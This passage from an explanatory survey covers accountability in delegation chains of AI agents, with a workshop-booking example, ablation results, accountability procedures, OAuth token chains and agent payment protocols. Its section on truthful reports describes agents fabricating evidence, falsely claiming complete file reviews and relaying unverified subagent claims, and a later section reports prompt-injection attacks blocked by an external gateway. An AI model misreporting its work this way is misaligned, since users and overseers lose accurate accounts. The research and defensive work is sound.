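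The tests also involved few deep hierarchies, so the results give limited evidence about long delegation chains. Nguyen and colleagues classified the structures RCM's agents formed on Claw-Eval and found that only 3.3% were cascades through several levels, while 35.2% were simple sequences.

### What the responsibility score measures

Nguyen and colleagues also scored how each method dealt with failures on Claw-Eval, using GPT-5.4. A failure here is an explicit error from a tool or the environment, such as a timeout or an item being out of stock. The overall responsibility score is the average of four measures:

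| Measure | Definition | RCM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicate | Failures that an agent later reported | 100.0% | 95.8% (AgentVerse) |
| Monitor | Failures followed by a relevant change in action | 99.0% | 95.7% (AgentVerse) |
| Intervene | Changes in action that fixed or got round the failure | 67.0% | 64.3% (AutoGen) |
| Fulfilment | Average task completion | 65.4% | 58.4% (AgentVerse) |
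| Responsibility | Average of the four | 82.8% | 72.6% (AgentVerse) |

Combining the second and third measures shows RCM's advantage more clearly. Its agents changed course after 99% of failures and succeeded in 67% of those attempts, so they dealt with about 66% of all failures, compared with 46% for AutoGen and 39% for AgentVerse. Under most methods, agents noticed failures but often could not fix them.

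These measures miss the kind of failure that ruined the workshop. A booking system that accepts a reservation for the wrong day returns no error, so the agent would have nothing to report or fix. "Communicate" also counts an agent's report whether or not it reaches the delegator, so it does not show that agents answered to the right party. Each method is scored only on the failures it ran into, so the percentages do not all refer to the same set of problems.

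Nguyen and colleagues found that methods with higher responsibility scores also did better on the tasks. Their published averages for the 11 methods give a correlation of about 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. Part of this is built in, because task completion makes up a quarter of the responsibility score and is also the largest part of the task score:

task score = safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness)

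Without Fulfilment, the correlation is still about 0.85. Even that figure is probably too high, because robustness measures how often a tool works again after an error, which overlaps with Intervene.

### What happened without each part

Nguyen and colleagues ran a better test on Claw-Eval with GPT-5.4 by removing parts of RCM. The last column shows whether each change mainly affects what agents are responsible for, whom they are responsible to, or both.

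| Change to RCM | Task score | Responsibility score | Relation affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8 | 82.8 | |
| No explicit delegator responsibility | 60.4 | 68.5 | For |
| No explicit delegatee responsibility | 50.4 | 65.0 | Both |
| No commitment lifecycle | 56.6 | 47.8 | Both |
| No links between supporting commitments | 60.8 | 68.9 | Mainly for |
| No communication protocol | 46.7 | 69.3 | Mainly to |
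| Most relevant agent gets the task first | 61.5 | 73.9 | For |
| Random agent gets the task first | 59.1 | 67.5 | For |

Removing the delegator's responsibility lowered performance by 12.4 points. This is the most direct evidence for RCM's main addition to Singh's commitments, the duty to monitor and recover delegated work. Removing the delegatee's responsibility lowered performance by 22.4 points, but that took away both the duty to do the task and the duty to report to the delegator, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

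Removing the communication protocol caused the largest loss, 26.1 points. The delegatee uses the protocol to send reports and evidence to the delegator, so this change relates most closely to "responsible to". However, agents also use it to propose and accept tasks, which determines what they are responsible for. Removing the lifecycle likewise affects both kinds of responsibility, since its statuses show whether work is due and whether the delegator has approved it.

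All seven reduced versions scored below AgentVerse's 66.5, so RCM seems to depend on its parts working together. These results also weaken the claim that responsibility and performance rise together, since the correlation between the two scores across the seven versions is only about 0.13. The version without the protocol had the worst task score but the second-best responsibility score. Seven versions are too few for a firm conclusion, but a high responsibility score does not guarantee good task performance.

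The last two rows complicate the advice to name one lead. RCM normally gives the task to all 16 agents at the start, and this worked better than giving it to one, even the most relevant one. This is probably because the tools were scattered, so a single starting agent had to find the others, two candidates at a time. Many agents could still begin the work while one lead was responsible for checking the result, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test that arrangement.

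None of these changes removes only the "to" relation. An experiment could isolate it by keeping every task, duty and message the same but sending the delegatee's reports to a randomly chosen teammate instead of its delegator. If the task score then fell, the loss would come from the agents answering to the wrong party.

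## Asking for an account and acting on it

A delegatee's report is useful only if the recipient can question it and act on it. A commitment specifies who must report to whom, but not when the account-taker may demand a full account, what the account must contain, who judges it, or what happens next.

### Three phases and four remedies

Cranefield and Oren take their procedure from research on public administration. It begins when the account-taker notices a poor result, and it has three phases. In the information phase, the account-giver reports what it did. In the debate phase, the account-giver answers the account-taker's questions and defends its conduct. In the judgement phase, the account-taker reaches a conclusion and decides what should follow.

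An imperfect result doesn't always justify an inquiry. If a taxi driver estimates that a trip to the airport will take 20 to 30 minutes, the passenger can't reasonably complain about a trip of 25, even if 20 was possible. Even if the taxi arrives late, complaining may take the passenger more time than it is worth, unless she missed an expensive flight. An organisation may still inquire into a small failure because its rules require it or because others could learn from the answer.

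An agent has to keep a trace while it works so that it can answer questions later. The trace should show what the agent knew at each decision, which options it considered, why it chose one, and what happened. Another program might be able to analyse the whole trace, but a person would probably get lost in it, so the account-giver can start with a summary and add detail as the account-taker asks for it. Cranefield and Oren leave open how an agent should choose what to omit.

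After the debate, the account-taker can choose among four remedies, a list that Cranefield and Oren take from Gibbons's work on public services:

| Remedy | Meaning | Workshop example |
|---|---|---|
| Redress | Putting the result right, directly or by another route | Booking a room for 12 March |
| Compensation | Paying for the harm | Repaying the $1,000 |
| Sanction | Penalising whoever was responsible | Giving the venue agent no more work |
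| Guarantee of non-repetition | Changing rules, training or monitoring | No deposit until someone has compared the dates |

A remedy can make sense even if nobody was at fault. If a contractor followed every safety rule and an accident happened anyway, a tribunal can clear the contractor and still recommend a new rule.

### An inquiry after an earthquake

Cranefield and Oren illustrate the procedure with a fictional relief operation, in which a human operator supervises robots and drones from several countries. A supply robot gives way to a rescue robot on a narrow route and takes a detour, where it meets an obstacle not on its map. The supplies are hours late, and wounded people in the area get much worse.

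The operator asks the supply robot for an account, and it provides its route. The operator asks why it did not take the direct way, and it replies that the rescue robot was there. The rescue robot confirms that it was on a high-priority rescue, and the operator accepts this. The operator then asks why the supply robot did not request a new aerial map. Its rules allowed this only if its map was at least a day old, and the map was two hours old.

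The robot had followed its rules, so the operator changes them. In an earthquake, a map will now count as out of date after one hour. The operator also sends a large drone with the supplies, and orders the mapping drones to postpone maintenance so that they can fly more often.

The last of these remedies backfires a few days later, when several mapping drones stop working because they have missed their maintenance. The operator's supervisor demands an account from the operator, who turns out not to have consulted a technician. An account-taker can therefore make mistakes too, so it also needs somebody to answer to.

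Remedies can also accumulate. Cranefield and Oren compare this with universities, where staff complain of having to document more and more of their work. In the scenario, one drone's battery fails in the cold. Every drone then has to run a new battery check, though perhaps only those from warm countries need it.

The procedure requires different abilities from the two parties:

| Stage | Account-giver | Account-taker |
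|---|---|---|
| Before the task | Choose a plan it could defend later | Set a standard that is good enough, not perfect |
| During the task | Decide which facts to keep | Notice poor results |
| Information | Select the facts that answer the question | Decide whether an inquiry is worth its cost |
| Debate | Explain its reasons | Ask "why" and "what if" questions |
| Judgement | Change its plans or rules as the remedy requires | Decide who was at fault and predict what each remedy would do |

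Cranefield and Oren present most of these abilities as open research problems. They suggest that large language models could advise on the debate and the choice of remedies, if developers can stop them from making things up.

### The right to ask and access to the facts

Baldoni and colleagues have worked out the information phase formally. As in their coverage test, R(x, u) means that agent x is responsible for task u. They add an accountability agreement:

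AA(x, y, r, u)

Here x is the account-giver, y is the account-taker, and r is a condition. Once r holds, y may ask x for an account of u, and x must provide it. If r becomes impossible, the agreement lapses.

The agreement obliges x only to explain what happened. It does not imply that x performs u, or that anyone does. On the yoghurt production line, for example, a supervising agent may have to explain to a user why a cup is empty, although filling cups is a machine's job.

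An agent could therefore agree to account for something it knows nothing about. To prevent this, Baldoni and colleagues add a structural condition. An agent can be accountable for a task only if it is responsible for the task itself or can demand accounts from the agents that are. Those agents may rely on others in turn, but every branch must end with an agent that is responsible for the step in question. For filling the cup, the structure looks like this:

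1. AA(supervisor, user, r, fillCup)
2. AA(filler, supervisor, r, fillCup)
3. R(filler, fillCup)

The condition r is that a cup and the filler are both in place, since before then there is no filling to ask about. The user asks the supervisor for an account, and the supervisor asks the filler, which Baldoni and colleagues call a feedback chain. If the supervisor had no right to ask the filler, it would have to answer the user without being entitled to the facts.

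Baldoni and colleagues call an account "sound" if it comes through such a structure. Soundness guarantees that the information comes from an agent in a position to know, but not that the agent tells the truth.

### When the yoghurt line runs out of lids

The line's workflow was production = (takeCup ∧ enableFiller) · fillCup · putLid, and a packager is responsible for the last step. Suppose the packager has no lids left. The account then travels to an agent that can act on it:

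1. The packager produces an account of the fault, outOfStock.
2. It sends the account to the supervisor, under an agreement that covers putLid.
3. The supervisor is responsible for a recovery step, orderProduct, and orders more lids.

In Baldoni and colleagues' own version, the filler reports the missing lids. This is probably a slip, because they make the packager responsible for putLid, and their structural condition requires the responsible agent to give the account.

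To include the recovery step, they extend the workflow with an alternative ending. Written out in full, it is:

production ∨ (outOfStock · orderProduct)

The line can now finish either by completing the yoghurt or by running out of lids and ordering more. Baldoni and colleagues track progress by working out what remains of a workflow after each event. In the table, 0 means the workflow can no longer finish, and ⊤ means nothing remains to be done.

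| Latest event | Original workflow | Extended workflow |
|---|---|---|
| fillCup | putLid | putLid ∨ (outOfStock · orderProduct) |
| outOfStock | 0 | orderProduct |
| orderProduct | 0 | ⊤ |

"Finished" here means only that the line has reached a state its designers accept. The filled cup still has no lid, and the workflow has no step for adding one when the delivery arrives. The method also works only for faults somebody foresaw. Ordering lids could fail too and would need its own recovery step, so designers have to decide when to stop adding such steps.

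An account need not wait for a failure. Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2021), in *Reimagining Robust Distributed Systems through Accountable MAS*, give each agreement a template that specifies when the account-taker may ask, what the account must contain, and what should follow. They programmed three templates for a factory cell that presses metal plates, with one of its robots as the account-taker:

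| Situation | When the robot may ask | Content of the account | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plates are running short | At any time | Number of plates left | Slower production at ten plates or fewer |
| The lifting table does not rise | After the failure | Which motor stopped | A repair appointment |
| A person is near the press | After a warning | Reason code and the person's position | Emergency stop if the person is too close |

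Each account is short and contains what the next step needs. The repair staff, for instance, need the number of the motor but not a history of everything the table did that morning.

### Why a penalty does not clear the road

Many designs for teams of agents rely on sanctions to make agents do their jobs. Baldoni and colleagues object to this, giving the example of a courier who cannot deliver a parcel because a fallen tree blocks the only road. A fine would give the courier a reason to try harder, but more effort would not clear the road. If the courier instead gives an account of why the parcel can't be delivered, that account could reach someone who can have the tree removed.

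A sanction can even prevent the organisation from getting an account, because in some arrangements an agent that has paid its penalty no longer owes an explanation. The organisation then collects the fine but never learns about the tree.

Sometimes an agent can't do its task as agreed because of another agent's work. In *Computational Accountability in MAS Organizations with ADOPT* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2018), Carol hires Bob to smooth some old walls and Alice to paint them white. Bob uses a dark filler because he has an open tin of it. Alice now needs twice as much paint as she expected and can't do a good job on the agreed terms. Penalising her would not help Carol, who needs to hear about the filler and talk to Bob. Bob may not deserve a penalty either, since nobody told him which colour to use.

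Sanctions can be appropriate when an agent could have done the job and did not. But whoever asks for the account usually needs it to find out whether the agent could have done the job, and the agent is less likely to answer honestly if every admission of failure leads to a penalty.

### Accounts that nobody can demand, or that nobody uses

An account may never be given because no one is entitled to ask for it. In Baldoni and colleagues' software, a request fails if the agreed condition does not hold, or if asking is not part of the requester's job. If the coordinating agent may ask about the venue booking only after a reported error, it can never ask, because the booking system accepted the wrong date without reporting one. A payment or a deadline is a better condition because it does not depend on anybody noticing a fault.

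An account can also reach the right party and change nothing. Baldoni and colleagues address this with a rule that requires the account-taker, once it has the account, to start a suitable recovery step if one exists. *Accountability in Multi-Agent Organizations* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2023) extends the model with patterns for how an account affects an agent's goals. Such rules don't help when an agent lacks the power to act, as with the agents in the DeepMind swarm that reported cheating but could not stop it.

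Correcting one failure may not prevent the next. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real sessions between software developers and coding agents, looking for episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. When a session had at least one such episode, the next session on the same project also had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% when the earlier session had none. Difficult projects may explain part of this difference, but it suggests that developers often get a failure put right without a guarantee that it won't be repeated.

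### How truthful agents' reports are

The most serious failure is a false account, because whoever asked for it may have no reason to look further. In 22.6% of the 16,118 episodes that Tang and colleagues found, the agent reported inaccurately on its own work. Episodes of all kinds became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but the share involving inaccurate reports grew. These figures include only problems that developers noticed and complained about.

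Experiments can compare every report with what the agent did, and the accuracy they find varies widely. The highest was in *AutoformBench* (2026), which set agents tasks in advanced mathematics in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In 2,959 of 2,969 cases, agents correctly reported whether they had succeeded, and in the other ten they falsely claimed success. The agents could presumably run such a check before reporting, which few other jobs allow.

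File reviews produced much worse results. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code of a payment service, and planted defects for them to find. A file counted as opened if the agent saw even one line unique to it. Agents still left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of the reports on those runs were misleading.

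| Files opened and final report | Share of 1,140 runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| All files opened | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Some unopened, and the report admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Some unopened, and the report did not mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Some unopened, and the report claimed a full review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

The agents that admitted to a partial review missed the most defects, but their users at least knew to look again. Users who were falsely told that a review was full had no such warning. Smyth and colleagues designed the reviews to be demanding, and simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates don't apply to all work.

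Delegation did not make the reports more honest. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to use sub-agents, the agents together opened more files, but 83% to 100% of the reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading, depending on the model. Smyth and colleagues also quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5, in which the company acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". When that happens, the account comes through a proper feedback chain but may still be false.

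An agent may also treat handing over a step as finishing it. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) asked models to report what stage a scripted task had reached. In one experiment, the researchers took away a tool the model needed and assigned the remaining step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the task was no closer to being done. The researchers made both changes together, so the handover may not account for the whole rise. But every delegator in a chain has likewise handed over a step that someone else still has to finish.

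Some newer models make the opposite mistake. In a test with simulated telephone customers, GPT-6 Astra always identified the stage correctly in the middle of a task, but once the task was complete it did so only 48.1% of the time and otherwise reported an earlier stage. Understating progress is safer than falsely claiming success, but it could lead a delegator to have the same work done twice.

An agent that meets an obstacle may invent evidence. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, describe a task in which an agent had to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend. The label was unreadable, and one agent told the user so. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the label's file name, emailed it to the friend, and reported that it had sent the label. The second agent got the higher score for completing the task. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes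 cases in which logs contain lines such as "No results found!" shortly before a confident answer. One tactic it describes was to write a report and then analyse it as if it were a source.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of misleading report. Falsification is making a false statement, such as the claim about the label. Concealment is leaving out a known fact that the report should contain, and equivocation is using evasive wording to play down a known problem. An account-taker that checks only whether each statement is true will miss most concealment.

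The nine models that Zhang and colleagues tested misled users at widely different rates. An AI judge found no deception by Claude Opus 5 in any run on which the judge reached a decision. But in Smyth and colleagues' tests, the same model misled the user in 59% of its incomplete file reviews. A good record on one kind of work is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave on another.

A more capable agent is not necessarily more willing to admit failure. *CURA* (2026) compares two agents that operated a computer on the same 361 tasks. The stronger agent's claims of completion were right 80.7% of the time and the weaker agent's 44.9%, but the weaker agent admitted failure 142 times and the stronger one never did. A model's description of its own habits is also a poor guide to its behavior. In *AgentHabit* (2026), 14 models chose "explicit admission" as their usual way of correcting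 a mistake in 96.4% of answers, but they did this in only 22.9% of the corrections observed.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may be partly to blame, though they did not test this. If the people or programs that grade a model see only its final report, they may rate a false claim of complete work above an honest admission of partial work. This would be another case of the sanction problem, because the grading would penalize the admission.

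### Checking an account

It seems to help if whoever asks for an account can check the facts directly. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. Agents falsely claimed success in almost half of their failures in the airline and retail cases, but in 3% of their failures in the telecom cases, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system. The telecom tasks differed in other ways too, so the customer's access may not be the whole explanation.

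AI judges given the transcript were bad at spotting false success in these conversations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification, because confident closing messages misled them. A simple program trained on the agents' wording scored 0.83. The judges included older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current ones may do better. It would still be safer to compare an account with records that the account-giver did not write.

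### The account the venue agent owes

Suppose the venue agent booked a room for 21 March instead of 12 March. The workshop needs three accountability agreements, all of which take effect once the deposit has gone out or its deadline has passed:

- AA(coordinating agent, user, r, room)
- AA(venue agent, coordinating agent, r, room)
- AA(payment agent, venue agent, r, deposit)

Under these agreements, the user's questions to the payment agent have to pass through the coordinating agent and the venue agent, which keeps each agent answerable to the one that gave it work. The user and the coordinating agent should both have direct access to evidence such as the booking confirmation and the payment receipt, because any agent relaying it could distort it.

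The coordinating agent asks the venue agent for an account of the room. An adequate one would contain the following:

| Part | What the venue agent reports | Where the coordinating agent can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A room for 12 March, for at most $4,000, by 10 February | Its own request |
| Result | A room for 21 March, and no room for 12 March | The venue's booking confirmation |
| Actions | Entered 21 March in the booking form on 8 February, then asked the payment agent for $1,000 on 9 February | The form and the message |
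| Cause | The request said 12 March, but the trace does not show why the form says 21 March | The trace |
| Checks | None between the booking and the payment | The trace |
| Other agents | The payment agent sent $1,000 to the right venue and never saw the user's request | The payment receipt |
| Current position | The venue will not refund the deposit | The venue's reply |

The account should say that the cause of a mistake is unknown unless the trace supports a reason, because a language model can easily produce a plausible one after the event.

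In the debate phase, the coordinating agent could ask why the venue agent requested the deposit before anyone had compared the dates. The venue agent could answer that nothing in its instructions required a comparison. The coordinating agent could then ask whether a comparison would have prevented the loss. It would have, and the coordinating agent should have made it.

The venue agent has no money of its own to repay the $1,000, but the coordinating agent can try to remedy the mistake by looking for another room on 12 March. It has $3,000 left for the venue and the $500 it kept back, so the new room can cost at most $3,500. To prevent a repeat, it can hold back every deposit until it has compared the dates. Dropping the venue agent would make sense only if it often misreads dates, which one mistake can't establish.

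The coordinating agent now owes the user an account of the whole workshop. It can use the venue agent's account for most of it, with the confirmation and receipt attached. It must add that it had the user's request all along and never compared the dates, which the venue agent may have no way of knowing.

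## Passing on authority and keeping proof of who granted it

The coordinating agent needs control of the money to hold back a deposit until it has compared the dates. An agent that must pay a venue can't do so without access to an account, however reliable it is.

The opposite fault, sharing authority without recording who granted it, is harder to notice because the work still gets done. Suppose the user leaves card details in a file that all four agents can read, and a $1,000 payment later appears on the statement. The bank's records show that the card was used, but not which agent used it or who told it to pay, so the user doesn't know whom to ask for an explanation. Every grant of authority should therefore leave a record of who made it, who received it, and what task it was for.

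### No delegatee gets more than its delegator has

A delegator can't pass on authority that it doesn't hold. Authority can therefore stay the same or shrink at each step of a delegation chain, but it can never grow. The workshop budget follows this rule:

| Agent | Spending limit | What the money is for | Left with its delegator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating agent | $6,000 | Anything the workshop needs | Nothing |
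| Venue agent | $4,000 | A room for 12 March | $2,000 |
| Catering agent | $1,500 | Food for 12 March | $500 |
| Payment agent | $1,000 | One deposit to the venue on the booking | $3,000 |

The last column is necessary because the rule compares only one delegatee with one delegator. The coordinating agent, which has $6,000, could give $4,000 each to the venue agent and the catering agent without breaking the rule, but together they could then spend $8,000. A delegator must therefore also subtract what it has already handed out.

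Awkwardly, the rule requires an agent to hold every power that any agent below it will need. The coordinating agent never pays anyone itself, but it needs the authority to pay so that the payment agent can eventually receive it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "meta-permissions", which govern what an agent may grant to others. A system could use these to let the coordinating agent pass on the power to pay without being able to use it.

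Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, states the rule for authority other than money. A scope S has four parts: the resources R that an agent may use, the types of action A that it may take, the classes of data D that it may handle, and the combinations of actions X that it must not carry out. If the delegator has scope S₁ and the delegatee's role has scope S₂, the delegatee receives:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

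The symbol ∩ keeps only what is on both lists, and ∪ combines the lists. Suppose the coordinating agent may search, book, pay and order food, while the venue agent's role allows searching, booking, paying and cancelling. The venue agent may then search, book and pay, but it can't cancel a booking because the coordinating agent couldn't. Prohibitions only accumulate. If the user has forbidden the coordinating agent to read the guest list and then email an outsider, the venue agent inherits the ban and can't lift it.

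### The intelligent delegation framework

Narrowing permissions is one part of the framework that Tomašev and colleagues published in February 2026. Its main requirements apply to the workshop as follows:

| Requirement | Proposal | Workshop example |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A delegatee gets only the permissions its part needs, and in risky work only while the task lasts | The payment agent can make one payment and then loses access |
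| Role boundaries | The delegator states whether the delegatee may split up the task or must follow a fixed specification | The venue agent may choose a room, but the payment agent may not choose a venue |
| Responsibility and accountability | An agent answers for everything it accepted, including its subcontractors' work | The coordinating agent can't excuse itself by blaming the venue agent |
| Monitoring | Each agent monitors its own delegatees and sends a signed summary up the chain | The venue agent reports on the deposit |
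| Verification | The delegator divides a task until somebody can check each result | Comparing the two dates becomes a task of its own |

The coordinating agent needs the signed summaries because it has no agreement with the payment agent and may be unable to observe its work. It relies on the venue agent's report and checks whether the venue agent is good at monitoring, perhaps through a certificate from a third party. But a signature proves only who sent a report, and the venue agent could sign one without checking it.

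For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens below it in the chain or stop and ask the person at the top for new authority. A firebreak would make sense before a non-refundable deposit but not before every step, because people who receive too many requests start approving them without looking, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge.

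The paper proposes the framework but includes no experiments. The tests of RCM and AutoSwarm give some support to monitoring and review. They did not cover the framework's ideas of firebreaks, signed reports passed up a chain, or automatically withdrawing permissions from an agent whose reputation suddenly drops.

### A token that lists who acted for whom

Programs usually prove their authority to a service by presenting a token, a piece of data that a trusted server issues. Many tokens follow OAuth, the standard behind the screens where you allow an app to see your calendar. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), also known as RFC 8693, added a way for a program to exchange one token for another.

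The standard distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the agent's token identifies only the user, so a payment the agent makes looks to a bank as if the user made it in person. Under delegation, the token identifies both a subject, the person whose rights are in use, and an actor, the program using them. Delegation is therefore better for accountability.

When a second agent takes over the work, the server can place the old actor's entry inside the new one. The workshop needs three steps:

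| Step | Event | Subject | Current actor | Earlier actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user authorises the coordinating agent | User | Coordinating agent | None |
| 2 | The venue agent trades in the token it got from the coordinating agent | User | Venue agent | Coordinating agent |
| 3 | The payment agent trades in the token it got from the venue agent | User | Payment agent | Venue agent, coordinating agent |

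Without its issuer and expiry time, the payment agent's token would look like this:

```
{
  "aud": "https://bank.example",
  "sub": "user",
  "scope": "pay_deposit",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "venue-agent",
      "act": {
        "sub": "coordinating-agent"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

Here "aud" is the service that should accept the token, and "scope" is the permission. The "sub" on the third line is the subject. Each "act" describes an actor, with the current actor outermost and the earliest innermost.

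When the bank decides whether to allow the payment, the standard requires it to consider only the outer fields and the current actor. The rest of the chain is "informational only". Even if the bank had good reason to distrust the venue agent, it couldn't refuse the payment just because that agent appears earlier in the chain. The chain is useful mainly to someone investigating afterwards.

An "act" entry contains only an actor's identity, so the investigator still couldn't tell from the token that the coordinating agent could spend $6,000 and the venue agent $4,000, or whether authority shrank at each step. As Muruaga points out, recording a chain is different from narrowing the authority passed along it. An agent may ask for a token with fewer permissions, but the standard leaves the decision to whoever runs the server.

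Cancelling authority is also difficult, because trading in one token for another does not closely link the two. If the user cancels the coordinating agent's token, the payment agent's token may keep working until it expires, unless the system's designers have added a way to pass the cancellation on. Short lifetimes limit the damage, and in one of Jones and colleagues' examples the new token lasts one minute.

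A token can also name a party that may act for the user. A server could then enforce a ban on further delegation by refusing to issue a token to any other party.

Engineers are trying to fill these gaps. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that the standard has no common rules for preserving and checking a chain across several exchanges. Their draft offers six formats, some of which disclose only part of the chain. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, wants one consistent way to represent actors across token types. There are now so many proposals that Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, found two unrelated ones named AAuth. For now, a company that wants a verifiable chain has to choose its own rules and persuade its partners to use them.

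### Enforcing the limits outside the agents

Muruaga's system, the Agentic Principal Chain (APC), assumes that an attacker will sooner or later take control of an agent, for example through instructions hidden in a web page. An agent in that position may ignore any limit in its prompt. APC therefore puts a gateway between the agents and the services they use. The gateway stores the chain, the limits and the history of the session where agents can't alter them, and it blocks any action that fails one of six checks:

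| Check | What must be true | Request that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent belongs to the recorded chain | A payment by an unknown agent |
| Scope | The action fits the narrowed scope and budget and completes no forbidden combination | A second deposit, if the limit is one irreversible action |
| Context | The request belongs to this task | A request copied from last month's workshop |
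| Approval | A high-impact action has a single-use approval for its exact details | A $1,500 payment with approval for $1,000 |
| Evidence | The gateway can record the action first | Any payment while the log is unavailable |
| Intent | The action fits the task declared at the start | Buying a laptop |

The evidence check prevents agents from using their authority without leaving a record. The budget limits things like the length of the chain, the number of irreversible actions and the cost of computing, but not the amount of a payment, so the workshop would need a separate check for the $4,000 limit.

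Muruaga proves that, under these rules, an agent can never reach more resources than the agent that delegated to it. Attackers who take over the payment agent can therefore do no more damage than its position allows. The proof holds only if every agent inherits a count of what the agents above it have already used.

Muruaga tested the gateway without depending on a model's good behaviour, by inserting the attacker's action directly after the agent's first legitimate one. These tests used AgentDojo, a public set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Muruaga also used another set, InjecAgent, to check whether the gateway would block an attacker's next action.

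| Attack | Succeeded without APC | Succeeded with APC |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out (AgentDojo) | 75–100% | 0% |
| Destroying data (AgentDojo) | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records or plans (AgentDojo) | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| Stealing data (InjecAgent) | 100% | 0% |
| Direct harm (InjecAgent) | 100% | 60.4% |

The zeros are less surprising given that the policy listed the combinations of actions those attacks needed. When Muruaga removed one forbidden pair from the list, 39.9% of the data thefts on InjecAgent succeeded. Attacks that did direct harm often needed only one permitted action, which a ban on combinations cannot stop.

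The checks also blocked some legitimate work. The share of users' tasks that agents completed fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody could.

Most of these results concern what one agent can do, so they are weak evidence about delegation. Muruaga tested delegation separately in 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight steps. The gateway gave the expected answer in all of them, allowing 23 and refusing 76. These tests show that the gateway follows its own rules, but not how well those rules would suit a company's real delegation chains.

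APC would probably not have saved the workshop deposit. The payment agent belonged to the chain, paid the right venue and stayed within its task. The wrong date was a detail of a permitted action, and Muruaga leaves such details to other safeguards. If the deposit had counted as high-impact, somebody would have had to approve it and might have noticed the date.

### What agent protocols record about the person

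The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard for passing tasks between agents from different companies. *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1* (Ghumare) dates version 1.0 to March 2026. Adoption is still limited, with 5 of 22 AI firms using it (Rijo, 2026, *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*).

A2A messages do not identify the user. According to A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*, the web connection that carries the messages must establish the user's identity separately. This is enough when a user's program contacts one agent, but if that agent contacts another, the second may receive only the identity of the program calling it. Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* describes how a company ran into this problem when it used A2A for its own assistant. A2A did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about where an answer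 came from for a second person to check it. The company would still choose A2A.

Since version 1.0 of the protocol, an agent can pause a task to ask for authorisation, and each agent above it can pause too, until the request reaches a person. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that the protocol doesn't define what the approval covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it, and has no standard way to tie it to the task. An agent also can't assume that the approval extends to later messages about the same task. AGNTCY offers an identity service for agents, so it has an interest in pointing out these gaps, but it quotes the specification directly on most of them.

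If the payment agent paused in this way, the user might eventually see a request to approve a deposit. Each company's software would determine whether clicking "approve" allowed one payment of $1,000 or any payment to that venue.

A mandate is a signed statement of what an agent may buy or pay for. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a checkout mandate, which goes to the merchant, and a payment mandate, which goes to the companies that handle the money. If the user is present, they approve the exact purchase. Otherwise, they approve limits in advance, and the agent later signs for a particular purchase with its own key. The merchant must then check the purchase against those limits using ordinary code rather than a language model.

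AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limit, so the user's mandate could have saved the deposit by restricting the booking to 12 March. If the venue's checkout had listed the date, its software would have had to refuse a booking for 21 March.

AP2 accepts mandates signed by approved companies that provide agents, as well as those signed by the user. UCP, a shopping protocol that uses AP2's mandates, likewise allows signing with the platform's key instead of one tied to the user's payment credential. In those cases, the merchant has the platform's assurance that the user agreed, which is weaker evidence than the user's signature.

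Version 0.2 of AP2 also does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, so the coordinating agent has no standard way to pass its mandate to the venue agent. The protocol preserves evidence for disputes but does not specify how to resolve them. Tomašev and colleagues, who examined AP2 in early 2026, found no way to hold back a payment until somebody had checked the work.

### What a valid credential proves

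If the payment agent's token is valid, the bank knows that a server it trusts has authorized this kind of payment on the user's behalf. But the bank may not know whether the payment agent presented the token. Jones and colleagues' examples use bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. A system can stop a thief from using the token by tying it to a key that only the agent has, as AP2 does when the user is absent.

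Permission to do a task also doesn't show that the task was done well. The payment agent was authorized to send the $1,000, and a bank that checked the token perfectly would have made the same payment, but the workshop still has no room on 12 March.

The token also does not show who must answer for the loss. Its subject is the user because the payment used the user's rights, but the payment agent is accountable to the venue agent. The coordinating agent, which is liable to the user for the deposit, appears only in the innermost entry. The token would look the same if the coordinating agent had handed over all its liability along with the work. Whether the payment legally binds the user is a separate question.

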